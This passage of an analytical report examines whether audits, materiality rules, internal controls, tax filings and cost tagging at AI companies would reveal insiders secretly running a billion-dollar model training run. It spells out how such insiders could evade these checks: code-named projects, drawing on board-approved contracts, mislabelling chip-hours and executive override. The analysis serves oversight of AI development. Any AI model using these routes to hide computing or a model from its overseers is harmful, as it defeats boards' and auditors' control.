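| The company can measure the item precisely | Yes for a cloud bill, less so for depreciation or shared costs, which depend on estimates |
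| The error masks a change in earnings or another trend | Possibly, since costs in the wrong line distort the gross margin |
| The error hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts | Only if it changes a figure that analysts forecast |
| The error turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse | Only if it changes profit |
| The error concerns an important part of the business | Probably |
| The error affects compliance with regulation | Only if the regulation depends on the misstated figure |
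| The error affects compliance with loan terms or other contracts | Only if the contract depends on the misstated figure |
| The error increases managers' pay | Only if bonuses depend on the misstated figure |
| The error conceals an unlawful transaction | Yes, if the run involved one |

The loss-to-profit test could catch one of the false stories at Anthropic. If insiders had passed off a $1 billion cloud bill as new equipment in the first half of 2026, they could have turned the $693 million operating loss into a profit of about $307 million, before any depreciation on the equipment. An auditor who found that error could not credibly call it immaterial.

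The test of whether an error affects an important part of the business matters most at the largest companies. The SEC staff use the example of a fairly small segment that managers have described as important to the company's future profits. An AI laboratory inside Microsoft or Alphabet would fit that description well. An error in the laboratory's results could be material even if it were far below $6.7 billion, but only if the company reports those results separately.

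Regulation is a weaker reason to call the error material than it first appears. The billion-dollar run would exceed the threshold in California's SB 53, but a developer's duties under that law depend on the amount of computation, not on which expense line records the cost, so correcting the line would not change them. The wording about compliance seems better suited to cases such as a bank that overstates its capital, and it would have to be stretched to cover a false entry that helps insiders hide the run from a regulator.

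The test for unlawful transactions depends on facts that the auditor is unlikely to have. Training a model in secret is not a crime in itself. An executive who uses a billion dollars of the company's computing to build a model for personal use may well be misappropriating it. Even the traditional 5 percent rule, as the SEC staff describe it, made an exception for misappropriation by senior managers. The case is harder if the executive builds the model for the company and only hides it from the board.

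The staff also say that if managers and auditors expect a known error to move the share price sharply when it comes out, they should count that as evidence that the error is material. News of a secret model would very likely move the price, but investors would be reacting to the model rather than the expense line, and the bulletin doesn't settle how to treat such a case.

The auditor can apply the nine tests only after finding an error. The PCAOB concedes that it is ordinarily not practical to design procedures to find errors that are material only because of their nature, and ISA 320 contains a similar statement. Auditors plan their procedures around the size of errors and consider the nature of an error after they find it. If Microsoft's auditor happened to find $50 million of research computing charged to customer service, it would look like a routine cost-allocation mistake, and without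 knowing about the secret run the auditor would have little reason to treat it as anything else.

### How companies and auditors use the thresholds

Studies of actual audits suggest that auditors treat 5 percent as a flexible convention. Acito and colleagues summarise several of these studies. In one, the manuals of six of the eight largest audit firms suggested or required 5 percent of pre-tax income. Another, by Choudhary and colleagues, used PCAOB inspection data on the dollar thresholds auditors had set. As a share of pre-tax earnings, these thresholds varied considerably around 5 percent, mainly because auditors had adjusted the earnings figure or used a different benchmark.

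A study by Hallman and colleagues used audit reports from the United Kingdom, where auditors disclose more about how they set materiality. In about half of the audits, the auditor raised the earnings benchmark by adding back unusual or non-cash items. Auditors did this more often when the company was making losses or gave investors its own adjusted profit figure. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made a loss and gave investors an adjusted profit figure. That figure, which leaves out share-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts, was $1.6 billion, according to Nolan. Five percent of it is $80 million, which is also almost exactly 0.5 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the period, so the actual threshold may be close to that.

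When someone finds an error in a company's accounts, managers first judge whether it is material, and the auditor has to agree. If they decide it is material to past accounts, the company must restate them and warn investors not to rely on the old ones. If not, the company can correct the error less prominently or leave it alone. Acito and colleagues studied 108 cases from 2009 to 2015 in which managers had called an error immaterial and the SEC had asked them to explain why.

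In about half of the cases, the managers' own explanation showed that the error had distorted at least one period's earnings by 23.7 percent or more, and in three-quarters by at least 7.9 percent. The managers mostly admitted this openly, but often argued that the percentage made the error look worse than it was because earnings had been unusually low in that period. The researchers compared the earnings with other periods and found 17 to 26 percent of those arguments suspect. The SEC did not challenge any of them. It disputed some part of the explanation in about 16 percent of the cases, and the size of the error in only 6.4 percent.

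In about 40 percent of the explanations, companies acknowledged that at least one of the nine circumstances in SAB 99 suggested the error was material, but still concluded that it was not. The SEC was more likely to challenge those explanations.

These errors are not typical, because the SEC tends to ask about difficult ones. Managers may also have improved their reasoning once they knew the regulator would read it. But the SEC asked for an explanation of only about 4 percent of the 2,748 corrections the researchers started from, so it never questioned most such judgements.

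Insiders who hid a run by attributing its research costs to customer demand would be putting costs in the wrong line of the accounts. Errors of this kind made up 36 percent of those the SEC left alone but only 22 percent of those it asked about. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other differences, such as the size of the error, but they had expected these errors to get less scrutiny because they don't affect net income. If the chief financial officer is one of the insiders, the company's argument that the error is immaterial may come from someone who helped create it.

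The auditor has a good answer to the claim that such an error cancels out in the total, because the SEC staff expect auditors to consider each error separately and to compare it with individual lines and subtotals as well. A billion dollars was 13 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 and 5 percent of its research and development expense.

### The threshold applies to the error, not the purchase

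Readers who learn that OpenAI's threshold may be about $131 million often assume that its auditor would investigate any secret project costing more than that. But the auditor compares the threshold with the misstatement:

misstatement = amount recorded − amount the accounting rules require

This formula does not include the size of the purchase. The table applies the formula to three of the false stories, with thresholds of $131 million for OpenAI and $6.7 billion for Microsoft.

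| What the accountants record | Size of the purchase | Misstatement | By size alone, at OpenAI | By size alone, at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud bill for the secret run, as general research | $1 billion | None | Not an error | Not an error |
| The same bill, as the cost of serving customers | $1 billion | $1 billion in each of two lines | Material | Below the threshold |
| A new cluster, with depreciation starting 100 days late | $5 billion | $274 million | Material | Below the threshold |

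In the first row, the insiders have lied about what the computing was for, but the accounts are right. SAB 99 doesn't change this, because it covers only departures from accounting rules and expressly leaves aside whether an event might matter to investors for non-financial reasons. A lower threshold would make the auditor test more transactions, possibly including this bill, but the bill would pass even at a threshold of one dollar because it is recorded correctly.

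## How external auditors test what money was spent on

Even when a company has correctly recorded the cost of a secret training run, the auditor has to check the record by reading contracts, visiting data centres and questioning staff. An auditor who spends weeks reviewing a company's computing bills might also learn what the computing was for.

Auditors test a figure by looking for evidence of the specific claims behind it, called assertions. For a purchase of chips, the main assertions are that the chips exist, that the company recorded the right amount, and that the cost is on the right line of the accounts. The purpose of the chips isn't a separate assertion, so auditors need to know it only when the right line depends on it, or when something about the deal makes them suspect fraud.

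The table shows what an auditor could learn from each stage of the work about the chips or cloud computing behind a billion-dollar run.

| Stage | Existence | Amount | Classification | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | Shows which lines need most testing | Managers' general account of their plans |
| Selecting items | None until the auditor examines them | None until the auditor examines them | None until the auditor examines them | None |
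| Invoices and contracts | Good | Strong | Usually enough to tell equipment from a service | Only the reason that staff wrote down |
| Inspecting equipment | Strong for chips the company owns | Weak | Whether a cluster is in use or still under construction | That the chips are running, but not which job |
| Confirming with suppliers | Strong | Strong | Contract terms help to tell a lease from a service | Very little |
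| Comparing costs with expectations | Indirect | Good if the expectation is precise | Can reveal costs on the wrong line | A gap may prompt a question |
| Journal entries | Weak | Can reveal false entries | Can reveal costs that someone moved between lines | Only the entry's description |

### Deciding where to look

An audit begins with risk assessment. The auditor learns how the company earns and spends its money, reads the minutes of board meetings, questions managers and staff, and judges which accounts are most likely to contain a material misstatement. The audit team must also discuss how someone could use the accounts to commit fraud. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, lists warning signs that include rapid growth and high vulnerability to changes in technology, both of which apply to any frontier AI company.

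That should make the auditor wary, but mostly about revenue. A team that decides revenue is not a fraud risk has to write down why, and the PCAOB does not require this for research spending. Even theft counts as fraud under the standard only if it makes the accounts materially wrong. A team that thinks hard about fraud at an AI company will therefore look for inflated sales, understated costs and missing equipment, and may never consider a secret model whose costs are all recorded correctly.

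### Selecting transactions by the dollar

A large company has too many transactions for auditors to check every one, so they test a sample. One common method, monetary-unit sampling, treats an account as a long row of dollars. The auditor picks dollars at regular intervals from a random starting point and examines every invoice that contains one of them. A big invoice takes up more of the row than a small one, so the auditor is more likely to pick it.

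The gap between the chosen dollars depends on tolerable misstatement, the working threshold for errors:

interval = tolerable misstatement ÷ confidence factor

chance of selection = size of item ÷ interval, up to a maximum of 1

An auditor who wants 95 percent confidence and expects to find no errors uses a confidence factor of 3.0, which comes from the chance that a sample misses every false dollar. In a $10 billion account with a tolerable misstatement of $100 million, the sampling interval is $100 million divided by 3.0, or $33.3 million, so the auditor picks 300 dollars. If $100 million of the account were false, each pick would have a 99 percent chance of landing on a genuine dollar, and the chance that all 300 did so would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

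The estimated tolerable misstatement for OpenAI is close to $100 million. At $100 million, its auditor would be certain to select any item over $33.3 million, including a billion-dollar order, which is 30 times that size. Microsoft's tolerable misstatement might be about $5 billion, or three-quarters of its estimated overall materiality. The sampling interval would then be $1.67 billion, and the auditor would have a 60 percent chance of selecting the order. Auditors who get some of their assurance from the company's controls or from other tests can use a lower confidence factor. With a factor of 1.0, the chance of selecting the order falls to 20 percent at Microsoft but stays at 100 percent at OpenAI.

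Splitting the order into smaller invoices would hardly help the insiders at OpenAI. If they split it into a thousand invoices of $1 million, the auditor would have only a 3 percent chance of selecting any given invoice, but less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing them all. Splitting would help a little more at Microsoft. If a cloud provider billed a 100-day run in three monthly invoices of $300 million each and a final one of $100 million, scattered through the ledger, the auditor would have about a 48 percent chance of selecting at least one.

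These figures are for version B, where the company rents $1 billion of computing. In version A the chips cost about $5 billion, so even Microsoft's auditor would certainly select the purchase if it were a single order. In version C the insiders move chips the company already has, so there is no purchase to select.

In most cases where a purchase exists, the auditor will probably select it for testing. This does the insiders little harm, because the item passes if the invoice is genuine and the chips or computing time are real, as they are here.

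### Invoices, racks and suppliers

After selecting an order, the auditor compares the ledger entry with the purchase order, contract, delivery record, invoice and bank payment. The auditor checks that the amounts and dates agree and that someone with the authority to approve the order did so. These documents normally show whether the company bought equipment or a service, which is enough to tell an asset from an expense. They seldom show what the engineers meant to compute. A chip supplier's invoice lists chip models, quantities and prices. The company's own purchase request may include a reason, but the insiders would have entered "data-centre expansion" to hide the real one.

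The insiders don't need to forge anything, since a real purchase from a real supplier leaves a full set of authentic paperwork. If they did forge a document, the auditor might well miss it. According to the PCAOB, audits rarely involve authenticating documents, and nobody expects auditors to be experts at it.

Auditors can also inspect the equipment in person. They take serial numbers from the company's list of assets and look for those chips in the data centre, which would expose chips that the company recorded but never received. To find chips that the company received but never recorded, they check serial numbers from the racks against the list. If they suspect fraud, they can visit unannounced.

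A visit might expose one of the false stories in version A. If the records list a cluster as still being tested by engineers, but power readings show it has run at full load for three months, an auditor could fairly ask whether depreciation should have started. The engineers could reply that a long test at full load is normal for new hardware, and the auditor would need a specialist to dispute that. In version B a visit is of little use, because the cloud provider owns the chips and keeps them in its own building.

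For rented computing, the auditor can instead write directly to the provider to confirm the balance owed or the terms of the contract. A reply from outside the company is usually better evidence than the company's own paperwork, although the PCAOB warns that a supplier colluding with managers could send a false one. Auditors who have identified a fraud risk may also phone the supplier or write to a particular person there. In version B, an honest provider would confirm that it supplied 500 million chip-hours and charged a billion dollars for them, which would support the company's accounts. The provider may not know which model its customer trained, and an auditor checking a balance has no reason to ask.

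A former stock-exchange trader makes a similar distinction for investors in a SiliconANGLE guest column, *The AI boom's missing balance-sheet question* (2026). The column separates the electrical load a customer requests from the load a site can deliver, the load it has connected and the load it uses, and argues that each needs its own evidence. It is an opinion piece about whether investments will pay off, not about secret models, but the distinction also illustrates the limit of an equipment inspection. An auditor can establish that a cluster is connected and drawing power without learning what work it is doing.

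### Comparing costs with expectations

Auditors also estimate what a cost should be and compare their estimate with the ledger. Suppose a company has contracts for 5 billion chip-hours at $2 each. The auditor expects a cloud bill of $10 billion but finds $11 billion in the ledger. If the company's tolerable misstatement is $100 million, the auditor has to investigate the $1 billion difference.

The finance staff repeat what the insiders told them, that the research teams ran more experiments than planned. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules Relating to Auditing Standard No. 18* (2014) includes the related-parties standard, which restates a general rule that questioning company staff does not by itself produce sufficient evidence. The auditor therefore asks for documents and receives the provider's invoice for another 500 million chip-hours, which settles the amount. A curious auditor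 might also ask for a list of the experiments, but the accounts would be just as accurate without it.

The PCAOB also warns that several people at a company may give the auditor the same misleading explanation for an odd result. In this case, most of them would believe the explanation because they had heard it from the insiders, so they would seem honest to the auditor.

Recalculating the depreciation on the company's own chips would not reveal a hidden run, and the estimate of the chips' useful life is a bigger concern for the auditor. In January 2025, Meta (2025) lengthened the estimated life of certain servers and network equipment to 5.5 years and expected this to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion, nearly three times the cost of the run. An auditor looking for large errors in Meta's server costs would sensibly focus on that estimate. The PCAOB also requires auditors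 to review selected estimates from the previous year for signs that managers have been biased in one direction.

Comparisons work better when insiders have put research costs on the wrong line. The PCAOB suggests that auditors respond to a fraud risk by comparing profit margins, by month or line of business, with their own expectations. If someone charged a billion dollars of secret research to customer service, the cost of serving each customer would jump for a few months and then fall back. The insiders would have to explain the jump, and higher demand would be a weak explanation if sales had not also risen.

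Auditors of listed companies must also test journal entries, the individual postings that make up the ledger. They often use software to search the entries for signs of fraud. The PCAOB's examples include entries in rarely used accounts, entries by people who don't normally make them, round numbers, and late entries with little or no explanation.

The entries for versions A and B would show none of these signs, because the usual clerk would post the usual supplier's bill to the usual account. The search would be more useful in version C if an executive told someone at the end of the quarter to move $1 billion from research to customer service. That entry would be late, for a round amount and hard to justify. But insiders who took the chips from customer service could leave them labeled as customer service, and the monthly entries would not change.

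### Testing the split between research and customers

When a company reports its costs by function, the auditor has to check how the company divided its computing costs between research and serving customers. This check is the closest an ordinary audit comes to examining how the chips were used.

The company usually gives the auditor a report of chip-hours by type of use. The auditor recalculates the split, checks that the report covers all computing, and tests the controls over who can label a job or change its label. The auditor may also pick some blocks of computing time and ask for evidence that the labels are right.

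If a secret run took a tenth of all chip-hours and insiders labelled it as serving customers, an auditor who picked 25 blocks of chip-hours at random would have a 93 percent chance of picking at least one from the run. The auditor could detect the false label by checking customer records, which would show no requests handled by those chips, but not by checking a manager's spreadsheet that repeated the label.

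If the insiders labelled the same run as research, the auditor could pick all 25 blocks from it and find no error, because research is the correct category. To check the split, the auditor needs only enough detail to choose between two headings, not the much more thorough test of matching all the spending to detailed usage logs.

### When auditors must ask about business purpose

PCAOB standards sometimes require auditors to find out why a company made a deal. Paragraphs 66 to 67A of *AS 2401* apply to significant unusual transactions, which are significant deals that fall outside the company's normal business or look unusual because of their timing, size or nature. Under a looser rule for financial years that began before December 15, 2014, the PCAOB told auditors to understand the "business rationale" of any such deals they became aware of during their work. The current rule sets out steps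 for investigating the "business purpose" of every such deal the auditor identifies.

The auditor must read the documents and compare them with what managers have said about the deal. They also check whether the right people approved it and, where the other parties have significant obligations, whether those parties can afford to meet them. The auditor must then judge whether the deal's purpose, or lack of one, suggests that the company made it to falsify its accounts or conceal the theft of assets.

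A chip order for a secret run would probably pass this check. If the auditor asked why an AI company wanted the chips, the insiders could truthfully answer that it wanted to train models. Most of the warning signs on the PCAOB's list concern deals with little economic substance. They include needlessly complicated structures, deals that reverse soon after the end of the year, and deals that help managers reach a financial target. A straightforward purchase of working chips has none of these features.

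Under one item on the list, the auditor has to consider whether managers have discussed the nature of the transaction and its accounting with the audit committee or the board. This could cause the insiders trouble, because if managers had never presented a billion-dollar cloud contract to the directors, the auditor might raise it with them. The insiders would be safer in version A, where the board probably approved the chips as part of a data-centre project.

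The auditor takes these steps only after deciding that an order is unusual, and a data-centre order rarely would be unusual at the largest companies. Meta's servers and network equipment had cost $98.0 billion by the end of 2025, up from $68.4 billion a year earlier, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. Construction in progress held another $50.5 billion, and a $5 billion cluster would be about a tenth of that account. Morales (2026), in *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims*, relays an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have made around $1.65 trillion of commitments, mostly for data centres, that aren't yet on their balance sheets. A billion dollars is less than a thousandth of that total.

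The answer could be different at Anthropic, which buys so little equipment outright that a $5 billion order would be unusual in both size and nature, although a billion-dollar addition to its cloud contracts would not be. At any of these companies, an odd deal structure, an unknown supplier or a signature on the last day of the year would probably attract more attention than the amount. Insiders could avoid all three by using the company's standard contract with its regular supplier.

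The rules on related parties are harder to avoid, but they apply to fewer deals. A related party is typically a director, a senior executive, a major shareholder, a close relative of one of them, or a business that one of them controls. Under the standard in the SEC notice, now *AS 2410*, the auditor must ask managers for the business purpose of each deal with a related party, and why the company didn't deal with someone unrelated. The auditor must also question others in the company likely to know, such as its lawyers and internal auditors, and ask the audit committee whether any member has concerns.

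The auditor has to test whether the managers' list of related parties is complete, partly by reading the minutes of board and committee meetings. If the auditor finds signs of a related party that managers have not disclosed, the auditor must do more than ask them about it.

This would matter if an executive had the laboratory rent chips from a firm that the executive secretly owned, or sent computing to an outside company to build a private model. If the laboratory used its regular cloud provider, it would matter only if that provider was a related party. Some cloud providers own large stakes in the AI companies they supply, and a stake that brings significant influence can make the two related parties. The auditor would then ask about the purpose of their contracts, and "we need computing for research" would be a reasonable answer. In version C the chips never leave the company, so there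 may be no other party to ask about.

### The research tax credit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) asks about the purpose of spending more directly than auditors do. Its *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) require companies claiming the research tax credit to justify it for each "business component". This can be a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that the company will sell, lease, license or use in its business, so a model that an executive built purely for personal use would not qualify. The company must also show that it was trying to discover technological information and that most of the work was experimentation to improve the component.

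For tax years beginning after 2025, most claimants must also complete Section G of the form, which lists these components (KPMG, 2026). According to Grant Thornton, companies had expected the requirement to start a year earlier, but the IRS postponed it in October 2025. Companies that use the calendar year as their tax year will therefore first have to file these lists in 2027.

A company lists its components from the largest down until they cover 80 percent of its qualifying research costs, or until it reaches 50 components. For each component, it gives the cost of wages, supplies, rented computers and contract research. Companies that amend an old return to claim a larger credit have faced similar demands for longer. KPMG (2025) described a rule requiring them to identify every component in the claim, along with the research activities and costs. The IRS has since reworded its instructions,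 but it still asks for the Section G details of each component in such a claim.

In version B, this should put a billion dollars of rented computing beside the name of a project. Leaving it out would also cost the company between about $111 million and $140 million in credit that year, depending on another tax election. That range assumes the simplified version of the credit, which is worth 14 percent of qualifying costs above a base amount. Tax staff who started from total research expense and looked for everything they could claim would ask why a billion dollars was missing. A company with no tax to pay would have less reason to claim the credit promptly, since it would have to carry it forward.

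However, insiders have several ways around the list. They could use a code in place of a name, which the IRS accepts as long as the code matches the company's records. They could also include the run in a component for a model that everybody knows about, so that the IRS would see a real project with an inflated cost.

The rules on computers exclude much of the spending. The form has no column for depreciation on a company's own chips, so most of the cost in version A would never appear. A company can count rented computers only if they are off its premises and it is neither their operator nor their primary user. Ordinary cloud services fit this rule because many customers share the machines, but a company that leases a whole hall of servers for itself may well be the primary user. Many of the largest clusters could therefore be missing from the list even if the company is hiding nothing.

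Under an IRS arrangement called the ASC 730 Directive, a company with at least $10 million of assets can base its research tax credit claim on the research expense in its audited accounts, if the accounts show that expense separately. It then makes one entry, "ASC 730 Directive", in Section G. If this entry covers at least 80 percent of the qualifying costs, the company does not have to name any projects. The tax examiner would then be relying on the auditor, who would have checked that the spending was research without needing to know which model it paid for.

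Even a complete and truthful list would go only to the IRS. Tax returns are confidential, so investors would not see it, and directors would see it only if they asked. An IRS examiner who saw an unfamiliar model's name on the list could not tell whether the board knew about that model.

### What auditors disclose about data centres

Auditors of most large listed companies publish short descriptions of critical audit matters. These are issues that they discussed with the audit committee, that relate to material accounts or disclosures, and that required especially difficult judgement.

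Ernst & Young (EY) addressed AI infrastructure in its audit report on Meta's 2025 accounts. Meta had entered a joint venture to develop a data-centre campus and kept the venture off its own balance sheet. EY had to examine whether Meta controlled the venture, so it considered which activities most affected the venture's economic performance and whether Meta had the power to direct them. If Meta had controlled the venture and stood to bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from it, Meta would have had to add billions of dollars of debt to its accounts.

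The Wall Street Journal described EY's statement as a red flag. In *Beyond the hype*, deepquarry and McKenna consider that an overreaction, because auditors use these statements to point out difficult judgements and EY accepted Meta's treatment. EY had to study why the venture existed and who ran it, but its conclusion would have been the same whichever models Meta planned to train on the campus, so it did not need the information that could reveal a hidden run.

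SEC staff have focused on similar issues, saying at a conference in December 2025 that AI data centres require difficult judgements about who controls a venture, how to account for leases and how long assets will last. Investors may not learn much even about these judgements. Miguel Minutti-Meza, an accounting professor at the University of Miami quoted by deepquarry and McKenna, says most research has found that critical audit matters give investors little new information.

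The PCAOB also inspects the audit firms, and its inspectors sometimes find that even the standard tests were inadequate. The PCAOB (2026) reviewed 64 of PwC's audits in 2025 and found significant deficiencies in six, mainly in the testing of revenue and of long-lived assets, a category that includes servers. In a separate report on EY, the PCAOB (2026) found such deficiencies in three of the 64 audits it reviewed, and cautioned that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. Inspectors judge an audit against the PCAOB's standards, so an auditor who did not know about the model could still pass the inspection.

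## What finance staff and internal auditors can see

An external auditor tests a sample of a company's spending, mostly after the money is spent. The company's own finance staff handle every order and invoice, and they check whether the spending was planned and what it was for, which the auditor can usually skip. This brings them closer to the purpose of a training run than most outsiders get, but they rely on a few words someone else typed into a form to learn that purpose.

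### From budget request to invoice

Listed companies must by law keep controls over their spending, and large private companies generally keep similar ones. For a billion dollars of computing, the first control is normally the budget review, which happens months before anyone places an order. The head of research or infrastructure requests next year's budget, and finance planning staff check the arithmetic and question the price per chip-hour. They also ask why the computing is needed, and "more experiments" would be an ordinary answer at an AI company.

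Approval limits determine who has to sign an order. At a hypothetical company, a department head can approve up to $1 million, a vice-president up to $10 million and the chief financial officer up to $100 million, and anything larger goes to the board. Insiders could avoid the board by splitting a billion-dollar order into ten pieces, but this is an old trick that finance staff look for. Insiders would be safer using a contract that the board has already approved. If the company has committed to buy $20 billion of computing from a cloud provider over five years, its engineers draw on that contract every day without returning to the board for each additional billion.

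A $5 billion cluster would probably also go to an investment committee, a group of senior executives who review large purchases. They read a business case that forecasts what the chips will earn, and some committees check a year or two later whether the forecast was right. If the insiders promised that the chips would serve customers but first used them for a secret 100-day run, sales would start about three months late. The committee might ask why, but data-centre projects run late for many reasons, so the insiders could easily give a plausible one.

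Accounts payable clerks compare the supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and pay only if all three agree. Data-centre staff sign for chips, and an engineer confirms the provider's usage report for rented computing. This stops the company from paying for things it never received, but a hidden run passes because the company did receive the computing it used. It passes the external auditor's similar check for the same reason.

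| Control | Who sees the spending | What they see | The label they rely on | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request | Planning staff, chief financial officer | Amount, timing, team | The reason in the request | A and B |
| Approval limits | Whoever has authority to sign | Amount, supplier, contract terms | The project name on the order | A, and B unless an existing contract covers it |
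| Investment committee | Senior executives | Business case, expected return | The planned use of the chips | A, sometimes B |
| Matching order, delivery and invoice | Purchasing staff, data-centre staff, payables clerks | Quantities, prices, dates | The item description | A and B |
| Monthly comparison with budget | Finance analysts, managers who own budgets | Spending above or below plan | The budget line | A and B, and C if costs move between lines |
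| Charging costs to teams | Infrastructure staff, team leaders | Chip-hours by team or project | The tag on each computing job | All three |

Many companies charge the cost of shared computing to the teams that use it. Engineers tag each job with a team and a project, and software bills the team for the chip-hours at an internal price. In version C, where the company buys nothing new, these internal bills may be the only financial records that change.

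The 500 million chip-hours, at $2 each, must be charged to some budget. A team leader charged for hours the team hadn't used would complain, because the charge would use up the team's budget. The insiders therefore need a team leader who knows about the scheme or never reads the bill, or a catch-all account such as "shared research". A team leader's complaint is probably the finance system's best chance of catching version C, and it depends more on team leaders guarding their budgets than on anyone looking for fraud.

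### When the same customers cost a billion dollars more

Suppose the insiders take chips from research and tag the secret run as serving customers, so that it doesn't show up on any research team's bill. Over six months, this shifts $1 billion of recorded costs from research to serving customers. Total spending is on budget, and customers use the product exactly as much as planned.

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 supply realistic figures for revenue and costs. Kahn reports revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the tokens the company served to customers. The number of tokens in this example is invented. If the company served 1,200 trillion of them, each million cost $2. Finance analysts split any difference from the budget into a part that comes from usage and a part that comes from the cost of each unit:

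difference = (actual usage − budgeted usage) × budgeted unit cost + (actual unit cost − budgeted unit cost) × actual usage

Usage is on budget, so the first part is zero and the second part is the whole billion. The table compares this company with one ten times its size.

| Six months | Company, budget | Company, actual | Ten times larger, budget | Ten times larger, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
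| Revenue | $16.28 billion | $16.28 billion | $162.8 billion | $162.8 billion |
| Recorded cost of serving customers | $2.4 billion | $3.4 billion | $24 billion | $25 billion |
| Tokens served | 1,200 trillion | 1,200 trillion | 12,000 trillion | 12,000 trillion |
| Cost per million tokens | $2.00 | $2.83 | $2.00 | $2.08 |
| Gross margin | 85.3% | 79.1% | 85.3% | 84.6% |

The budgeted margin is close to the 85 percent that Palazzolo gives for Anthropic in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

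At the smaller company, the cost per million tokens is 42 percent over budget, and the analyst who covers the product would be the first to ask why. The analyst can rule out a price rise by reading the contract. That leaves chip-hours, which have risen from 1.0 to about 1.4 per million tokens, and only the engineers who run the service can explain the increase. They might say that a new model needs more computing per request, or that they are keeping spare chips ready for busy periods. If they don't know about the run, they are more likely to say that they never had those chips. The people who set prices and the chief financial officer, who has to explain a six-point fall in gross margin to the board, would also want an answer.

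At the larger company, the cost per million tokens rises by only 4 percent, so analysts there wouldn't investigate if they only look into differences of more than 5 percent. They would easily catch $1 billion with a threshold in dollars, or with a breakdown by product if the insiders had charged the whole amount to one product. The insiders could spread it over many products instead, but that would take more false tags and give more engineers a chance to notice one.

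A company's growth can also hide the run, just as its size can. Kahn reports that Anthropic's cost of revenue rose by 135 percent in a year, which puts it at about $1 billion for the first half of 2025, against revenue that EconoTimes puts at $1.163 billion. An extra $1 billion would have doubled that cost and turned a gross margin of about 12 percent into one of about minus 74 percent. By the first half of 2026, the cost of revenue had fallen from 88 cents to 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. With an extra $1 billion, it would have fallen to 21 cents, which would still have looked like a large improvement, so an analyst would have needed a very good forecast to see that anything was wrong.

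The insiders could even use falling costs to hide the secret run. If engineers found a way to serve the same customers with 42 percent fewer chips, the insiders could use the spare chips for the run and leave them tagged as serving customers. The cost per million tokens would stay on budget. But the engineers who made the improvement would wonder where the savings had gone, and they might already have told many colleagues about it.

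Investors have a cruder measure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a ratio that Anthropic calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by the cost of computing. It was about 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion and computing cost $5.6 billion. Version C would not change this ratio, because the total cost of computing stays the same. In version B, an extra billion dollars of rented computing in that quarter would have lowered the ratio to 1.76, still far above the 0.7 of six months earlier.

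Finance staff usually write a short explanation of each large difference for their managers. In a guest column for CFO.com, Gupta, an Amazon data scientist writing in a personal capacity, says that companies have begun to use AI agents to draft these explanations, and that many cannot yet say what control they have over the result. An agent that reads only the ledger and the tags would repeat the insiders' label. A hurried analyst might do the same, but could also ask an engineer.

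### How much spending companies can trace

All of this assumes that companies can trace their computing costs to a team or project, and many struggle to. The FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,192 people who do this work, known as FinOps (short for financial operations). Their companies together spend at least $83 billion a year on cloud services. Of those surveyed, 98 percent now manage spending on AI, up from 31 percent two years earlier. They named seeing AI costs clearly and allocating them to business units among their biggest challenges. The tool they most wanted but didn't have was detailed monitoring of AI spending, down to tokens and the use of each chip.

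CloudZero (2026), which sells software for tracking cloud costs, and its partner Benchmarkit surveyed 475 senior leaders. They found that in 78 percent of organisations, AI spending is included in the overall cloud bill without a separate line. CloudZero has a commercial interest in that finding, but it fits what the FinOps Foundation's respondents said. A company that cannot separate AI from the rest of its cloud bill is unlikely to be able to tell one training run from another.

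These are mostly companies that use AI, though, and their bills are small compared with a frontier laboratory's. The FinOps Foundation's respondents spend an average of about $70 million a year on cloud services. Harness' *State of AI in FinOps* (2026), a survey of 700 engineering leaders and practitioners, found that 20 percent of enterprises spend a million dollars a month on AI. Computing is the largest expense at a company like Anthropic, and research teams there compete for chips, so a frontier laboratory probably knows much better than these companies what each team used. The surveys also measure only whether companies have tags, not whether the tags are accurate.

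In the FinOps Foundation's survey, 78 percent of FinOps teams, which keep the tags, report to the chief technology officer or chief information officer, and only 8 percent to the chief financial officer. At organisations that spend more than $100 million a year, the teams average only eight to ten staff and three to ten contractors. If a frontier laboratory follows the same pattern and its technology chief is one of the insiders, the people best placed to notice 500 million mislabelled chip-hours would report to someone who wants the mislabelling to continue.

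### Overriding controls, and keeping secrets within the rules

Controls constrain employees more than executives. A payables clerk is not allowed to pay an invoice without a matching purchase order, but the chief financial officer can tell the clerk to pay it anyway. A chief executive can raise an approval limit, move a billion dollars into a "strategic reserve" that analysts don't review each month, or have engineers remove a cluster from the tagging system. Accountants call this management override. External auditors assume it could happen at any company, which is one reason they search journal entries for unusual postings.

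If an executive overrides a control, the clerk and the engineers involved would remember the strange instruction, and any of them might mention it to someone. But they may not know whom to tell, or may assume the executive had a good reason.

Under the structure Anthropic described in its stock-market filing, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects, and can remove, the directors who make up a majority of the board. Those directors could act against an executive who bypassed controls, if they heard about it. Other investors could not outvote the company's seven co-founders on most shareholder matters, because the co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote. They include the chief executive, who sits on the board, and the president, who chairs it. Owning votes doesn't give anyone the right to approve an invoice, and this is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic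 has bypassed controls.

The insiders may not need to override any controls if they can use a code name. Companies commonly give code names to acquisitions and unreleased products. Suppose a request reads "Project Heron, research computing, $1 billion" and is signed by the head of research. Finance staff can check that the budget has room, that the head of research may sign for that amount, that the supplier is real and that the cost belongs under research. The request passes all these checks. The staff know they haven't been told what Heron is, but under the company's need-to-know rules they aren't supposed to ask.

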